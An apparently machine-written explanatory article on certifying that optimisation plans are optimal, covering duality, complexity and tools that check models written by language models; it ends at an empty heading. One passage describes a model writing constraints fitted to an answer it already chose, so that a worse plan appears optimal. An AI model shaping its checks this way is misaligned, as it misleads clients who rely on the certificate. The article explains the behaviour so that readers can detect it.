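# Certifying that a recommendation is optimal or close to it

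## What it means to certify that an answer is good

In optimisation and computer science, certifying an answer means supplying data with it that let the recipient check a stated claim about the answer without repeating the work behind it or trusting whoever produced it. These data are called a certificate. Certification matters most when one party has far more computing power or skill than the other, as when a hospital network matches kidney donors by computer or a person asks an AI system for a plan. The stronger party, which makes the claim, is called the prover, and the weaker party, which checks it, the verifier. Either can be a person or a program.

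Certifying an answer is familiar for yes-or-no facts. Someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can provide the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can check the claim with one multiplication. A recommendation usually comes with a claim about quality instead, such as that no plan is better or that this plan is within 5% of the best. Such a claim is about how the plan compares with every alternative, including those nobody has looked at.

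Oertel's doctoral thesis *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization* (Lund University, 2026) gives a small example. Two campers need at least 700 g of protein and 4,060 g of carbohydrate for a week, and the shop sells only one-kilogram packs of rice (60 kronor), peanuts (40) and lentils (50). Asked for the cheapest basket, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, answered four packs of rice and three of lentils, for 390 kronor. One can check with a calculator that this basket meets both requirements and costs 390 kronor, but that does not show it is the cheapest. Five packs of rice and one of lentils also meet the requirements, for 350 kronor.

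To check whether 350 kronor is the minimum price, let r, p and l be the numbers of packs of rice, peanuts and lentils. The protein requirement is then r + 3p + 2l ≥ 7, and the carbohydrate requirement is 5r + p + 3l ≥ 27.07 (rounded). Because packs are whole, the left side of the carbohydrate requirement is a whole number, so it must be at least 28. Adding this to the protein requirement gives 6r + 4p + 5l ≥ 35. The price of the basket in kronor is ten times the left side, so every sufficient basket costs at least 350 kronor.

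A claim of optimality has two parts, a witness and a bound. The witness shows that a value is achievable. It is usually the plan itself, meaning a complete set of values for the decisions. The verifier checks that the plan is feasible (it meets every constraint) and calculates its objective, the number to make as large or as small as possible. The bound is a number proved to be at least as good as the value of every feasible plan. A single plan can't prove a bound, because proving a bound means showing that no feasible plan beats it. Listing all the alternatives works for a shop with three goods, but a problem with a hundred yes-or-no decisions has about 10^30 combinations. A bound therefore needs an argument, and most of the work in this field consists of turning such arguments into data that a simple program can check.

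### The relief truck

A relief organisation has one truck and two kinds of kit. A medical kit has a benefit of 5, weighs 6 units and takes 1 hour to pack. A food kit has a benefit of 4, weighs 4 units and takes 2 hours. The truck carries at most 24 units of weight, and the crew has 6 hours. With x medical kits and y food kits, the problem is:

- maximise 5x + 4y
- subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (weight)
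- and x + 2y ≤ 6 (packing time)
- with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

In this form, the problem allows fractions of a kit. Requiring whole kits moves it into a harder class of problems.

Suppose an adviser proposes two kits of each kind. The weight is 12 + 8 = 20, the packing time is 2 + 4 = 6 hours, and the benefit is 10 + 8 = 18. This load is a complete witness for the claim that a benefit of 18 is achievable. A crude upper bound on the benefit of any load, fractional or whole, is 24. Since x is never negative, the benefit 5x + 4y cannot exceed the weight 6x + 4y, which is limited to 24.

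The gap is the difference between the value of the current plan and the best proved bound, here 24 − 18 = 6. A gap of zero would prove the plan optimal, but a gap of 6 could come from a poor plan, a loose bound, or both.

### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), the standard survey of the subject, defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily checked proof that that output is right. It calls the whole proof a "witness", a wider use of the word than the one above. The idea is old, but a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, made it a design principle. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tested whether a network can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The program supplied a drawing when it answered yes, but nothing when it answered no. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who had started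 the library, a network that the program had rejected, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the mistake, which was in the code, not the published algorithm. They then added a certificate for the no answer, a piece of the network built on one of two patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings.

The same survey has a good example of a bound. The problem is to choose as many lines as possible in a network of twelve points, with no two chosen lines sharing an endpoint. Someone has found five such lines, which leaves two points over, so a sixth line is not obviously impossible. The certificate labels every point 0, 1 or 2 so that each line in the network either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points labelled 2. Four points are labelled 1, and each can touch at most one chosen line. Three points are labelled 2, so at most one chosen line can join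 two of them. Five is therefore the maximum. In LEDA, the program that solves this problem has 280 lines of code and the checker has 26.

What should one demand of a certificate? Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, work from a list that Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson drew up for programs that find cheapest sequences of actions:

- soundness: if the verifier accepts, the claim is true
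- completeness: every true claim of optimality has a certificate
- cheap production: an existing algorithm can emit certificates with modest extra work
- cheap checking: the verifier's running time stays reasonable relative to the size of the problem and of the certificate
- generality: many different algorithms can produce certificates of this kind.

Soundness protects the verifier, who needs to understand why it holds. Completeness matters mostly to the prover. Someone checking the labels on the twelve points doesn't need to know why a suitable labelling always exists, which is much harder to prove than soundness. The fourth demand, as worded, also leaves a loophole, because a certificate can be enormous and still take little work to check relative to its size.

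McConnell and colleagues also require simplicity, meaning that there must be an easy proof that a claim is true if its certificate passes. This rules out using a full record of the prover's program run as the certificate. The verifier could replay the record line by line, but that would only show that the program gave this answer, which could still be wrong if the program is incorrect.

In Dold and colleagues' design, one program validates the plan and computes its cost. A separate program takes that cost, the original task and the certificate, and verifies that no plan has a lower cost. Tools for validating plans are routine in their field, but Dold and colleagues describe the certification of optimality as still in its infancy.

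Certification is needed because optimisation software makes mistakes. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, cite numerous reports of solvers that returned infeasible plans or wrongly claimed optimality. Errors can occur even on very simple problems. Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 when asked to minimise x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, although no value of x satisfies both constraints.

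A certificate removes the need to trust the prover, but the verifier must still rely on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be a valid guarantee. It includes the checking program, the machine that runs it, and the verifier's own copy of the problem, because a prover that can alter the data can certify the answer to a different question. It also includes the problem statement. Oertel defines correctness relative to a formal specification, so a certificate cannot catch a mistake in the specification. If food kits really take three hours to pack, even a flawless certificate for the truck problem above certifies an answer to the wrong problem.

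A failed check can mean that the answer is wrong, but it can also mean that the prover ran out of memory before it finished writing the proof of a correct answer.

### From a number to yes-or-no claims

The theory of how hard such claims are to check covers yes-or-no questions, so a claim about a number has to be restated using thresholds. The claim "the best benefit is v" becomes two statements, that some feasible plan has a benefit of at least v and that no feasible plan has a benefit above v. The witness half supports the first statement, and the bound half supports the second.

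In the truck example, the load worth 18 proves that the best benefit is at least v for every v up to 18, and the bound of 24 proves that it is at most v for every v from 24 upwards. Everything in between is open. Stating that the best benefit lies between 18 and 24 therefore answers a whole range of threshold questions at once. It also shows that a better load could add at most 6 units of benefit, so a client can decide whether more computing time is worth paying for. Knowing only that "at least 21" remains unproved would not be enough to decide this.

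The exact optimum can be found using only threshold questions. If the kits can't be split, the best benefit is one of the seven whole numbers from 18 to 24, so three well-chosen questions are enough to find it. But each answer needs its own evidence, which for a "no" is a bound.

### Why short proofs of a bound can fail to exist

P contains the questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the questions whose yes answers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time, however long they take to find. *Duality Gap, Computational Complexity and NP Completeness* (2010), a survey of the area, describes coNP as the class of questions whose no answers have such certificates. P lies inside both NP and coNP, because a verifier can work out the answer to any question in P without a certificate.

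The question "Does some plan reach v?" is in NP, with the plan as the certificate. "Does every plan have value at most v?" is in coNP, since a single better plan shows that the answer is no. An adviser who recommends a plan as optimal has to prove that no plan is better, which is harder than refuting that claim.

The distinction would not matter to someone who could solve these problems outright, because a yes to one question is a no to its opposite. *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (2013) makes this point about the complexity classes in general. The asymmetry is in what a prover can show to someone with less computing power.

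Linear programs, which have a linear objective, linear constraints and decisions that may be fractional, avoid this difficulty because both halves have short proofs. The bound comes from dual multipliers, which are weights chosen so that the weighted sum of the constraints limits the objective. The crude bound of 24 used a multiplier of 1 on the weight limit and 0 on packing time. If a best value exists, the best such bound equals it. The survey on duality gaps notes more generally that problems whose best value is matched by that of a partner problem of this kind lie in both NP and coNP.

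*On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) studies linear problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers. For these problems, verifying that some plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, meaning that the question is in NP and every other question in NP translates into it. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard, whether or not they are in NP. Verifying the exact optimum is complete for the class DP, whose questions each combine an NP statement with a coNP statement. Bulut and Ralphs argue that verifying the exact optimum is the more natural question in optimisation, which seems right for a client who wants to know whether a plan is the best.

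If every true bound for such a problem had a short, checkable proof, the NP-complete question "does some plan exceed v?" would have short certificates for its no answers as well as its yes answers. Every question in NP translates into this one, so they would all have short certificates for no, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP differ.

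The result is about all inputs taken together, so particular inputs can still have very short proofs. The campers' basket has one, even though it involves whole packs. But nobody should expect a method that always produces a short proof.

### Long proofs, weaker claims, random questions

A proof that an answer is optimal can be long. McConnell and colleagues considered limiting certificates to a length polynomial in the input, but decided against it because the limit would confine yes-or-no questions with certificates to NP ∩ coNP. They cite Applegate and colleagues' proof that a particular round trip through 85,900 cities is the shortest possible. The proof divides all possible tours into groups and shows that no group contains a shorter one, as branch and bound does. Longer proofs take more work to produce and to check. When Vandesande and colleagues modified a leading solver to record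 its reasoning steps as proofs, the extra solving time was limited in most cases, but checking the proofs remained a challenge.

It is often easier to prove that an answer is close to optimal than to prove that it is optimal. *Certifying Algorithms* includes a small round-trip problem whose best tour costs 10. If roads may be partly used, instead of either used or not, the problem becomes easier and its optimum is 9. Relaxing a requirement can't raise the minimum cost, so no tour can cost less than 9. This proves that the tour of cost 10 costs at most about 11% more than the best one. The tour is in fact optimal, but the bound of 9 is too low to prove it. A certified gap is an upper limit on how much worse a plan is than the best one, and the actual difference may be zero.

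The remaining alternative is to give up certainty. Casting out nines, for example, checks a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by 9. It accepts 12 × 13 = 165, although the product is 156, because the two numbers differ by exactly 9. Comparing remainders after division by 7 exposes the error. Any fixed test misses some errors, and a dishonest prover can choose a wrong answer that passes. The verifier can prevent this by drawing the test at random after the prover has committed to an answer. For factors and a claimed product of up to about 1,000 binary digits, a theorem in the same survey implies that a test using a random prime below 2^53 accepts a wrong product with probability at most one in a million. The largest probability that a verifier accepts a false claim is called the soundness error.

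Interactive proofs extend the idea to a conversation. The verifier asks random questions, and each reply restricts what the prover can consistently say next. This suits quantities that can't be verified by presenting a single plan, such as the number of feasible plans or an expected value of 0.6. The main tool for verifying these quantities is the sum-check protocol.

### Kinds of guarantee

The word "certified" can stand in front of quite different promises. In the table below, every row also assumes a correct trusted base.

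| Guarantee | Example for the truck | What the verifier checks | What the verifier assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | No load has more benefit than this one | The plan is feasible, and a proved bound equals its value | The objective and limits describe what the client wants |
| Gap | This load is at most 6 units of benefit below the best | The plan is feasible, and the bound holds | As for the exact optimum; the true loss may be smaller |
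| Ratio | This method always reaches at least half the best benefit | A proof about the method that covers every input | The program follows the method, and the method produced this load |
| Count or expected value | The expected benefit, given the chances of road closures, is 12 | A direct calculation, or replies to random questions | The probabilities are right; with random questions, a small soundness error is acceptable |
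| Worst case over data | The load stays within 6 hours for all packing times in a stated range | The limit holds for every value in the range | The true packing times lie in the range |
| Confidence level | With 95% confidence, the average benefit is at least 10 | The calculation from the sampled trips to the stated figure | The sample is representative, and nobody selected the favourable trips |
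| Provenance | This program, run on these data, produced the load | A cryptographic proof of the run, or a repeat of it | The cryptography is secure; whether the program gives good answers is a separate question |

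## Writing the recommendation as a claim that can be checked

An instruction such as "load two kits of each kind" is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it to certify. It becomes a claim once someone has written down five things:

- the decisions: how many medical kits (x) and food kits (y) to load
- the objective: total benefit, 5x + 4y, as large as possible
- the constraints: the truck's weight limit, the crew's packing time, and no negative numbers of kits
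- the data: the benefit, weight and packing time of each kit, the 24 units and the 6 hours, all taken here as exactly known
- the tolerance: how far below the best load the client will accept, and how exactly a load must meet the limits.

Practitioners call the first four together a model, or a formulation, of the problem. Every certificate is relative to a model. For the truck, the claim is that, under this model, two kits of each kind is a feasible load and no feasible load has a benefit more than 6 units higher.

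Whether a plan counts as feasible can depend on how much error the solver (the program that searches for the best plan) tolerates. Suppose three equal shares of a budget must add up to 1, and the data file gives each share as 0.3333333. In exact arithmetic they add up to 0.9999999, so no plan is feasible, but a solver that tolerates errors of up to one in a million would accept the shares.

Ordinary requests also mix rules with preferences. "The load must include a food kit" is a hard constraint, while "The load should include a food kit if possible" is a soft one, which a plan may break, though doing so counts against the plan. In *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark that includes soft constraints, the language model has to infer the strength of each constraint from such wording. It also has to determine whether preferences apply in strict order of priority or as penalties in the objective. The two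 readings can lead to different plans, and a client may never have thought about which one they meant.

### A valid certificate for the wrong load

Suppose the adviser forgets to include the packing time. The problem is then to maximise 5x + 4y subject only to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, and the best load is six food kits, which weigh exactly 24 units and have a benefit of 24. The bound of 24 still holds because it doesn't depend on the packing time. The gap is therefore zero, and a correct checker accepts the load as optimal, even though six food kits take 12 hours to pack and the crew has only 6.

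An extra constraint is harder to notice than a missing one. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) discusses language models that reason in prose before they write a program for a constraint problem. Sometimes that reasoning already solves the problem, and the model writes its conclusions into the program, for example by leaving out options it has ruled out. Similarly, an adviser that had already decided on two kits of each kind might add x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. The benefit could then never exceed 10 + 8 = 18, so the proposed load would appear optimal. But three medical kits and one food kit weigh 22 units, take 5 hours and have a benefit of 19.

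The crew will find out on the day if the model leaves out packing time, but if the model includes an unnecessary constraint, the load still works and nobody has a reason to look for a better one.

### How well language models do the translation

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, tested language models on realistic problems. They started from MIPLIB 2017, a library of problems that practitioners submitted for testing solvers. Each problem is a list of formulas with no explanation, so experts worked out what each group of constraints was for and wrote a description in words, with the numbers in separate files. To check that a description was complete, the team asked several language models to rebuild the original problem from it. A description passed if any model succeeded at least once in eight attempts; otherwise, an expert reviewed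 it. The resulting benchmark, MIPLIB-NL, has 223 problems.

The team tested 14 systems on MIPLIB-NL, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and five smaller language models trained specially for this task. The median system got about 22% of the problems right at the first attempt (the mean was 18%), and GPT-5.1 did best, with 39%. On four older benchmarks of small problems, the medians were between 79% and 94%. One of the specially trained models scored 98% on an older benchmark and 1.4% on MIPLIB-NL.

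Problem size only partly explains the low accuracy. Average accuracy was 32% even on industrial problems with fewer than 500 variables and constraints, compared with 20% on those with 10,000 or more.

Programs that didn't run made up 45% of the failures, and programs that ran out of time made up 7%. These do limited harm because the client gets no answer. The remaining 48% were modelling errors. Common ones were a missing capacity limit, a rule applied to only some of the cases it should cover, and a decision linked to the wrong data. With errors like these, as with the packing time, a solver may well find the optimum of the wrong problem and correctly certify it.

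Newer results are only slightly better. In September, *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 40.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5.1 did in February, which suggests that the two tests differed in ways that affected the scores, such as the prompts. Neither test included the strongest language models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

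Both teams scored a translation by solving it and comparing the result with the reference. Zhang and colleagues required the optimal values to agree to within one part in a million. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) shows with small examples that this test can accept a wrong model and can reject a correct one. In one example, a workshop has 100 hours of machine time, and each desk (profit $50) or bookshelf (profit $30) takes one hour. It can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks, for $5,000, whether or not the model includes the sales limit, so a model without the limit would count as correct. If the profit on a bookshelf rose to $60, that model would recommend 100 bookshelves, 30 more than the workshop can sell. A correct model that uses cents instead of dollars fails the comparison.

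*Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* adds that this kind of scoring is uninformative when a problem has no feasible plan. Li and colleagues excluded 8 such problems from their scores, along with 15 with no established optimum.

The high scores on older benchmarks are also unreliable because, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), between 15% and 54% of benchmark annotations contain errors. Most benchmarks also start from a finished description of the problem, which *OR-License* (2026) contrasts with work in which the adviser must first find out what the client requires. On this evidence, a client should treat a language model's first formulation of an industrial problem as a draft.

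### Certifying a rewritten model

No program can prove that a model captures what the client meant, because the client's intention is not formally specified. But once the client has accepted a first model, a program can compare any later version with it exactly. Models are often rewritten because two correct formulations of the same problem can differ in solving time by orders of magnitude. AI agents now do some of this rewriting, and their mistakes can look like improvements because dropping a constraint often makes a problem easier to solve.

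Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker for such rewrites. It takes the original model, the rewritten model and a certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves two statements:

- every feasible plan of the original converts into a feasible plan of the rewritten model with no worse an objective value
- every feasible plan of the rewritten model converts into a feasible plan of the original with no worse an objective value.

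Together these make the two optimal values equal. Converting the original model's best plan gives a plan that is feasible in the rewritten model and no worse, so the rewritten model's optimum is at least as good as the original's. Converting the rewritten model's best plan proves the reverse. If one model has no feasible plan, neither does the other.

The truck model without packing time fails this test in one direction only. Every load that the correct model allows is also feasible without the time limit. But the load of six food kits, with a benefit of 24, has no counterpart in the correct model, because it is the only load within the weight limit with that benefit and it takes too long to pack.

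The criterion also works for approximate claims. Suppose an adviser proves that a plan is within 5 units of the best in the rewritten model. Converting the plan can't make it worse, and the two optimal values are the same, so the converted plan is within 5 units of the best in the original model.

#### A network with two links

It might seem simpler to require that both models have the same feasible plans. Bai and colleagues explain with a small example why this is too strict. A shipment of 0, 1 or 2 units, q, has to cross two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1 and opening the second costs 2. Each open link carries up to 2 units, and each unit delivered earns 2. Let a and b be 1 if the respective link is open and 0 if it is closed. The original model is:

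- minimise a + 2b − 2q
- subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b.

One open link is useless without the other, so an agent replaces the two decisions with a single one, z, which is 1 if both links are open and 0 if both are closed:

- minimise 3z − 2q
- subject to q ≤ 2z.

To convert a plan of the rewritten model into a plan of the original, keep q and set both a and b equal to z, which leaves the cost unchanged. To convert the other way, keep q and set z to 1 if anything is shipped and to 0 otherwise. If something is shipped, both links were already open, so the cost is again unchanged. If nothing is shipped, closing any open links can only lower the cost. Both models therefore have the same optimum, a cost of −1, with the links open and 2 units shipped.

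The original model has six feasible plans and the rewritten model has four. The original also allows the client to open one link and send nothing. A test that required identical feasible sets, or even a one-to-one match between them, would reject the rewrite for removing plans that nobody would want.

#### How the check works

The certificate gives each conversion as a set of formulas, with separate cases where necessary. RPX never solves either model, but it derives the conditions that the converted plan must satisfy: each limit on a variable, each whole-number requirement, each constraint and the comparison of objectives. The certificate has to prove all of these conditions for an arbitrary feasible plan, so the prover can't skip a difficult constraint.

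The proof steps are elementary and include adding inequalities in exact arithmetic, splitting into cases, and rounding. For example, if q ≥ 1, the constraint q ≤ 2a gives a ≥ ½, which rounds up to a ≥ 1 because a is a whole number. Six ready-made rules handle conversions that would otherwise take a great many cases or involve settling many linked variables together. One splits a combined shipment back into separate shipments for each destination.

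Bai and colleagues tested RPX on an AI agent's rewrites of all 240 problems in a standard MIPLIB benchmark set, the largest of which has 1.4 million variables. RPX accepted a certificate for every rewrite. The median check took 0.312 seconds, 95% finished within 10.1 seconds, and the slowest took 57.8 seconds. These times exclude reading the original model files and producing the certificates. The largest certificate takes up about a gigabyte. RPX also rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates that the team constructed and all 240 certificates that the team paired with the wrong models.

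The 240 acceptances are good evidence that a short list of rules can cover very different rewrites at industrial scale. They don't measure how often AI rewriting succeeds, because the team prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of RPX. It relates one numerical model to another, so someone has to check the translation from words separately. Its results depend on the checker being correct, but nobody has formally verified the checker's roughly 3,900 lines of code. Some correct rewrites may need a rule that RPX lacks. RPX also treats every decimal as an exact fraction, so it can give a different answer from a solver on whether a borderline plan is feasible. The paper leaves to future work a fully automatic system that produces both rewrites and certificates, and a general tool for converting a solver's plan back into the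 original variables.

### Three other ways to compare models

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter test. A language model suggests how to translate the decisions in one model into those in the other. A program then translates an optimal plan and tests whether it is feasible and equally good in the other model. The test would expose the missing packing time, because six food kits are not feasible in the correct model, but it would miss the missing limit on bookshelves, because 100 desks is the best plan with or without that limit.

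SOVER also uses a language model for the translation, but then passes both models to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Z3 looks for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids, such as 80 bookshelves, and then for two plans that the models rank differently. If neither exists, both models have the same best plans. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal report correct verdicts on 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear models. Z3 took 0.03 seconds on average, out of about 7 for the whole procedure. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that checking time can grow exponentially for industrial models with thousands of whole-number decisions, and that the check fails if the language model translates badly.

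A client who plans to reuse a model next month needs it to be right for next month's data too. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for a proof that covers every possible set of data. An AI agent writes both formulations in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It then tries to prove that plans in either formulation can be converted into plans in the other without changing their ranking.

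One of their examples shows why this generality matters. An earlier AI system forbade loops of three cities that include the first city, to speed up the search for shortest round trips. This is harmless with four or more cities, since no complete tour contains such a loop, but it makes the problem impossible with exactly three, because the loop is the tour. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid constraints from that system and four faulty reformulations from another project.

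FLARE was tested on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of them invalid, and judged all 54 correctly. Comparing optimal values wrongly accepted 7 of the 12 invalid pairs, and EquivaMap wrongly accepted 5. FLARE took about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. If it finds no proof, the result is inconclusive. If it finds one, the proof can be relied on only to the extent that the Lean text matches the actual formulations.

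| Checker | What it tests | What acceptance covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquivaMap (Zhai and colleagues) | One optimal plan, translated into the other model | That plan, for one set of data | All other plans and data |
| SOVER (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal) | Same feasible plans, in the same order of preference | All plans, for a problem of fixed size | Whether the extracted formulas match the models |
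| FLARE (Robbins and colleagues) | Conversion both ways, with the ranking preserved | All plans and all data | Whether the Lean text matches the formulations |
| RPX (Bai and colleagues) | Conversion both ways, into plans that are no worse | All plans, for one set of data | Whether the rewrite holds for new data |

The criteria also differ in strictness. The rewritten network model would fail SOVER because its feasible plans differ from the original's. It would also fail FLARE, because plans in the original have five different costs and plans in the rewrite have only four, so no conversion can preserve the full ranking. Both criteria allow a change of units from dollars to cents, but RPX does not, because it compares objective values on their original scale.

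### Testing the first model

All these comparisons need a trusted model to start from. A client who couldn't have written that model can still test it before relying on it.

A sensible first step is to have someone restate the constraints in plain words from the formulas alone, because a reader who has seen the original request tends to fill in what ought to be there. For the faulty truck model, the restatement would be "choose the kits with the most benefit that weigh no more than 24 units in total", and a client who knows about the crew's six hours would notice that they were missing. This check also catches preferences that have turned into strict rules and assumptions that nobody stated. Unstated assumptions can cause errors. When Robbins and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether pairs of formulations matched, it was right 96% of the time with every assumption spelled out, and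 76% when it had to supply the unstated ones itself.

Large models can be read back too, because industrial constraints come in families, such as "for every warehouse and every day, shipments must not exceed stock". A short description can cover thousands of formulas. However, reading back is a poor way to catch wrong numbers, since "2 hours" and "20 hours" sound equally reasonable.

Plans that the client already understands are a better test of the numbers. A load that worked last month should be feasible, and the model should assign it the right benefit. If the model rejects it, the model has an extra constraint or a wrong unit. Three medical kits and one food kit would reveal the unwanted constraint x ≤ 2 in this way. Plans known to be bad are most useful when each breaks exactly one rule. Five medical kits take only 5 hours to pack but weigh 30 units, so a model that allows them has the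 weight limit wrong. Six food kits weigh 24 units but take 12 hours, so a model that allows them has the packing time wrong. Comparing two plans that the client can rank from experience catches an objective with a reversed sign or a forgotten cost. These tests can't find a missing rule that no test plan breaks.

A second formulation can find some of those gaps if someone who has not seen the first model writes it from the same request. Comparing the two optimal values is quick, but it would miss the limit on bookshelves unless the client also varied the data. SOVER's method is more informative for small models, because a failed check can produce a specific plan that is feasible in one model but not in the other. The client can then decide which model is right about that plan without reading either one. Both formulations may still contain the same mistake if the request was ambiguous, and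 shared mistakes are probably more common if one language model wrote both.

The client should then save a dated copy of the model before anyone sees the recommended plan, so that neither the client nor the adviser can quietly change the rules later to suit a favourite plan. A language model could still work out an answer while writing the constraints and fit them to it. Each constraint in the saved copy should therefore trace back to a sentence in the request or an entry in the data, and the constraint x ≤ 2 traces back to neither.

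Sometimes people can spot a mistake in the model by looking at the recommended plan. Anyone who has packed a food kit, for example, would notice that the plan for six ignores packing time. For this reason, *Opt-Verifier*, a system that checks models written by language models, examines the solutions as well as the structure. The client should then correct the model openly, repeat the tests and check which parts of the old certificate still hold. After packing time is added to the truck model, the bound of 24 is still valid, because adding a constraint can't raise the best benefit. But the load of six food kits is no longer feasible, so the adviser has to supply a new one.

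## Certifying plans with linear costs and limits

The bound of 24 on the truck's benefit came from the weight limit alone. Using the packing time as well gives a better one. Choose a multiplier for each limit, u for weight and v for time, neither of them negative. Multiply each limit by its multiplier and add the results:

(6u + v)x + (4u + 2v)y ≤ 24u + 6v

Every feasible load satisfies this inequality. If the left side is at least the benefit, 5x + 4y, then the right side is an upper bound on the benefit. Since x and y can't be negative, two conditions are enough to ensure this:

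- 6u + v ≥ 5 (for medical kits)
- 4u + 2v ≥ 4 (for food kits).

With u = 3/4 and v = 1/2, both conditions hold with equality, and the inequality becomes 5x + 4y ≤ 18 + 3 = 21. A load of 3 medical kits and 1.5 food kits weighs 24 units, takes 6 hours and has a benefit of 15 + 6 = 21, so no load of whole or fractional kits can have a greater benefit.

Other multipliers that meet the two conditions give bounds that are true but looser:

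| Weight multiplier | Time multiplier | Combined inequality | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 5x + 4y ≤ 21 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.2x + 4y ≤ 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 6x + 4y ≤ 24 | 24 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.5x + 3y ≤ 15 | none, because both conditions fail |

The last row shows why the verifier has to test the conditions as well as calculate the right side. The inequality in that row is true, but it bounds a quantity smaller than the benefit.

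The same argument works for any linear program. Write the problem as: maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A has one row for each limit and one column for each decision. Let λ be a list of multipliers with λ ≥ 0 and Aᵀλ ≥ c. Then, for every feasible plan x,

c·x ≤ (Aᵀλ)·x = λ·(Ax) ≤ λ·b.

The first step uses x ≥ 0 and the last uses λ ≥ 0. This result is called weak duality, and it is all the verifier needs to understand. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. For a minimisation problem, the inequalities are reversed and the multipliers prove a lower bound.

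### When the bound meets the plan

Strong duality guarantees that if a linear program has a best value, some multipliers prove exactly that value, which weak duality alone does not guarantee. Dadush, Végh and Zambelli note in *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* that a problem with n decisions never needs more than n non-zero multipliers, counting those on conditions such as x ≥ 0. A model with a million limits on 500 decisions therefore has an optimality proof with at most 500 non-zero multipliers, although the verifier must still test the plan against all the limits.

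The gap between a feasible plan and a bound of this kind is a sum with one term for each limit and one for each decision. The term for a limit is its multiplier times the unused amount. The term for a decision is its value times the slack in its condition on the multipliers. No term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every term is zero. When the plan and the multipliers are both optimal, the plan therefore uses up every limit with a positive multiplier, and the condition holds with equality for every decision with a positive value. This property is called complementary slackness.

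With two kits of each kind, the benefit is 18 and the gap is now 3. The whole gap comes from the 4 units of unused weight, since 4 times the multiplier of 3/4 is 3.

### Proving that no plan exists

Suppose the client requires a benefit of at least 22, so 5x + 4y ≥ 22. The multipliers 3/4 and 1/2 prove that 5x + 4y ≤ 21. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no load meets all the requirements.

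Farkas' lemma guarantees that this kind of proof exists whenever no plan satisfies the linear constraints. Either some plan x satisfies Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, or there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ ≥ 0 and b·λ < 0, but never both. If both existed, λ·Ax would have to be at least zero and also at most b·λ, which is negative.

An adviser can therefore prove that a request is impossible, and the proof also helps the client decide what to change. The contradiction uses only the constraints with non-zero multipliers. If the client relaxed any of the others, the request would still be impossible, so the client has to relax the constraint on weight, packing time or minimum benefit.

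A linear program can also have no best value because the objective can improve without limit. The certificate is then a feasible plan and a direction in which the plan can keep improving forever without breaking a constraint. If the truck model had neither limit, adding medical kits would be such a direction. In practice, an objective that can improve without limit usually means that someone has left out a constraint.

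### Multipliers as prices

The multipliers also measure how much the client would gain from looser limits. Allowing one more unit of weight raises the best benefit by 3/4, and one more hour of packing raises it by 1/2. With 25 units of weight, for example, the best load is 3.25 medical kits and 1.375 food kits, with a benefit of 21.75. An extra hour of packing isn't worthwhile if the organisation has to give up more than half a unit of benefit elsewhere to get it.

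These prices hold only over a range. Suppose the truck can carry W units of weight and the crew has T hours. A load that uses both in full has (W − 2T)/4 medical kits and (6T − W)/8 food kits, and its benefit is 3W/4 + T/2. Neither number can be negative, so W must lie between 2T and 6T. With 6 hours, the price of 3/4 holds from 12 to 36 units of weight. Beyond 36 units, the crew spends all its time on medical kits, and extra capacity adds no benefit. With 24 units of weight, the price of 1/2 holds from 4 to 12 hours. Below 4 hours, the truck carries only medical kits and has spare capacity, so an extra hour adds 5 to the benefit.

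Outside the range, the multipliers still give a valid upper bound, because the conditions on them don't involve W or T. For a truck with room for 40 units, the old multipliers give a bound of 30 + 3 = 33 units of benefit, while the true maximum is 30. A client can therefore reuse an old certificate after a limit changes without underestimating the maximum benefit. If the benefit, weight or packing time of a kit changes, the client has to test the conditions again.

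### Checking compared with solving

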